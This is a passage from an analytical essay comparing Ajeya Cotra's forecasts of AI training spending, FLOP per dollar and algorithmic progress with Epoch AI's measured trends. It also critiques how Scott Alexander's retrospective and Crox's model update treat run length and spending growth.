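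Combining the errors requires some guesses. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the true hours are within a factor of 1.4 of Epoch AI's figure, that the hourly price was between $1.50 and $3, and that the useful work per hour is within a factor of 1.6 of the estimate. If these errors are independent and log-normal, the 80% ranges are:

- 0.25 to 0.64 for spending
- 1.8 to 5.7 for FLOP per dollar
- 0.7 to 2.2 for FLOP

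Spending was very probably below the projection, and FLOP per dollar was very probably above it. It is much less certain that the run was larger than projected, with odds of about two to one in favour. Multiplying the ranges for spending and FLOP per dollar as if they were independent gives 0.6 to 2.7 times the projected FLOP. That range is too wide because a higher hourly price raises spending and lowers FLOP per dollar by the same factor, so the price should cancel.

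The same reasoning helps with GPT-4, whose dollar cost is especially uncertain. Cottier and colleagues consider their chip-hour estimates accurate to within a factor of three and their prices for Nvidia chips to within a factor of two. GPT-4's FLOP estimate comes from the same chip-hours as its cost estimate, so the chip-hour error, the larger of the two, cancels out of FLOP per dollar. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much computation OpenAI got per dollar more accurately than how much it spent in total.

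### When run length counts separately

With rental or amortised cost, a longer run raises spending and leaves FLOP per dollar alone. With acquisition cost, the developer pays the same price for a cluster whether it trains for one month or six:

FLOP = acquisition cost × peak FLOP per second per dollar × utilisation × seconds of training

Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would take 51 days on 200,000 chips or 102 days on 100,000. At $50,000 per chip, the larger cluster implies 8 times the spending Cotra projected and 0.16 times the computation per dollar, while the smaller one implies 4 times the spending and 0.31 times the computation per dollar. The smaller cluster appears to provide twice as much computation per dollar only because the run uses it for twice as long.

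Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, made run length an explicit assumption for this reason. They asked how large a run the United States could complete by the end of 2027 if it spent $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme at its peak. They set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware, and assumed that an H100 provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar and that hardware improves on this by 30% each year. Under these assumptions, a 100-day run in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation would use 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A 200-day run would use twice as much with no extra spending on hardware.

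Physical measures of growth also need run length. Epoch AI breaks down the growth in the computation of the largest models since 2018 as follows:

| Component | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| FLOP per second per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Training computation, measured directly | 4.17 times | 3.74 to 4.62 |

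The annual growth factors of the three components multiply to only 3.6 because each component is missing data for different models. Among models with data for all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year.

None of these components is a dollar amount. Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by training time, grew about 2.6 times a year, close to the 2.4 or 2.5 times that Cottier and colleagues found for costs. The price of a chip-hour must therefore have stayed fairly steady while the chips got faster. They divided 2.4 by an estimated 1.2 for annual growth in training time, which implies that acquisition costs grew 2.0 times a year. Their direct estimate was 2.5, and they attribute the difference to the two analyses covering different models.

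### Crox's update and Alexander's retrospective

Run length also helps explain why later reviewers rated Cotra's spending forecast so highly. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI systems that speed up AI research. John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measured trends. Scott Alexander used Crox's comparison in a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten.

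Both reviews focus on effective compute, which is physical FLOP multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If new methods let a developer reach the same performance with a third of the FLOP, effective compute triples. Alexander's table compares yearly growth factors:

| Component | Cotra | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to spend | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Run length | not included | 1.5 |
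| Physical computation | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 10.7 |

The totals in Cotra's column are the products of her factors. Alexander instead writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year, and that it actually got 10.7 times better. The 3.6 seems to be a mistake, since it is the observed growth in physical computation. The real gap between forecast and outcome is wider than he suggests.

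Crox used similar figures to raise the growth rate in Davidson's model from about 2.5 times a year to about 12. That moved the predicted date for AI that could automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development, which cut the model's estimate of the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Together, the two changes moved the date to around 2030. The growth rates account for only about half of that shift, although Alexander credits the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers.

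#### Was Cotra close on spending?

Alexander concludes that Cotra was "pretty close" on both spending and FLOP per dollar, but his conclusion about spending growth depends on comparing two different quantities. The table's 1.7 for spending appears to be Epoch AI's figure for growth in the number of chips per run, and its 1.4 for FLOP per dollar appears to be growth in the speed of each chip, because both match Epoch AI's breakdown almost exactly. Cotra's 1.4 for spending is growth in the cost of a run, which depends on the length of the run as well as the number of chips.

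Alexander says that Cotra ignored run length, which he considers a reasonable simplification. But her model didn't need run length as a separate factor, because a dollar of run cost already pays for a fixed amount of chip time. Longer runs therefore count as spending under her definition. This means her spending growth of 1.4 times a year should be compared with growth of about 2.6 times a year in chip-hours, or 2.4 in measured costs. Over five years, growth of 1.7 times a year leads to a total 2.6 times higher than growth of 1.4 would, and growth of 2.4 leads to a total about 15 times higher.

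Cotra's spending forecast missed by much less than that, because the growth rates also cover different periods. Her rate of 1.4 times a year applies only from 2025. For the earlier years, which supply most of Epoch AI's data, she expected spending to grow fourfold a year, enough to raise AlphaStar's cost 1,000-fold by 2025. In 2020 dollars, Grok 4 cost about 400 times as much as AlphaStar. So she expected somewhat too much growth up to 2025 but was reasonably close on the level of spending that year. Her slower rate for later years looks too low if costs keep rising as they have.

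#### Algorithmic progress

By contrast, algorithmic progress was far from Cotra's forecast on any reading. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source, a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built yet.

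Alexander argues that AlexNet was a misleading benchmark. Later research found that measured progress varies by a factor of ten with task difficulty and is faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy improvements. Cotra's adjustment explains only part of the error, since even a 16-month halving time corresponds to growth of 1.7 times a year, well below 3.0.

The identity can take algorithmic progress as a third factor. If Cotra's 1.3 and Epoch AI's 3.0 had both held from 2020 to 2025, algorithms would have improved 65 times as much as she expected. Grok 4's effective compute would then be about 80 times the projection:

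0.40 × 3.2 × 65 ≈ 80

The factor of 65 is very uncertain because Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress runs from 2 to 6 times a year. Even at 2 times a year, it would be almost 9, a larger error than Cotra made on either spending or the price of computation.
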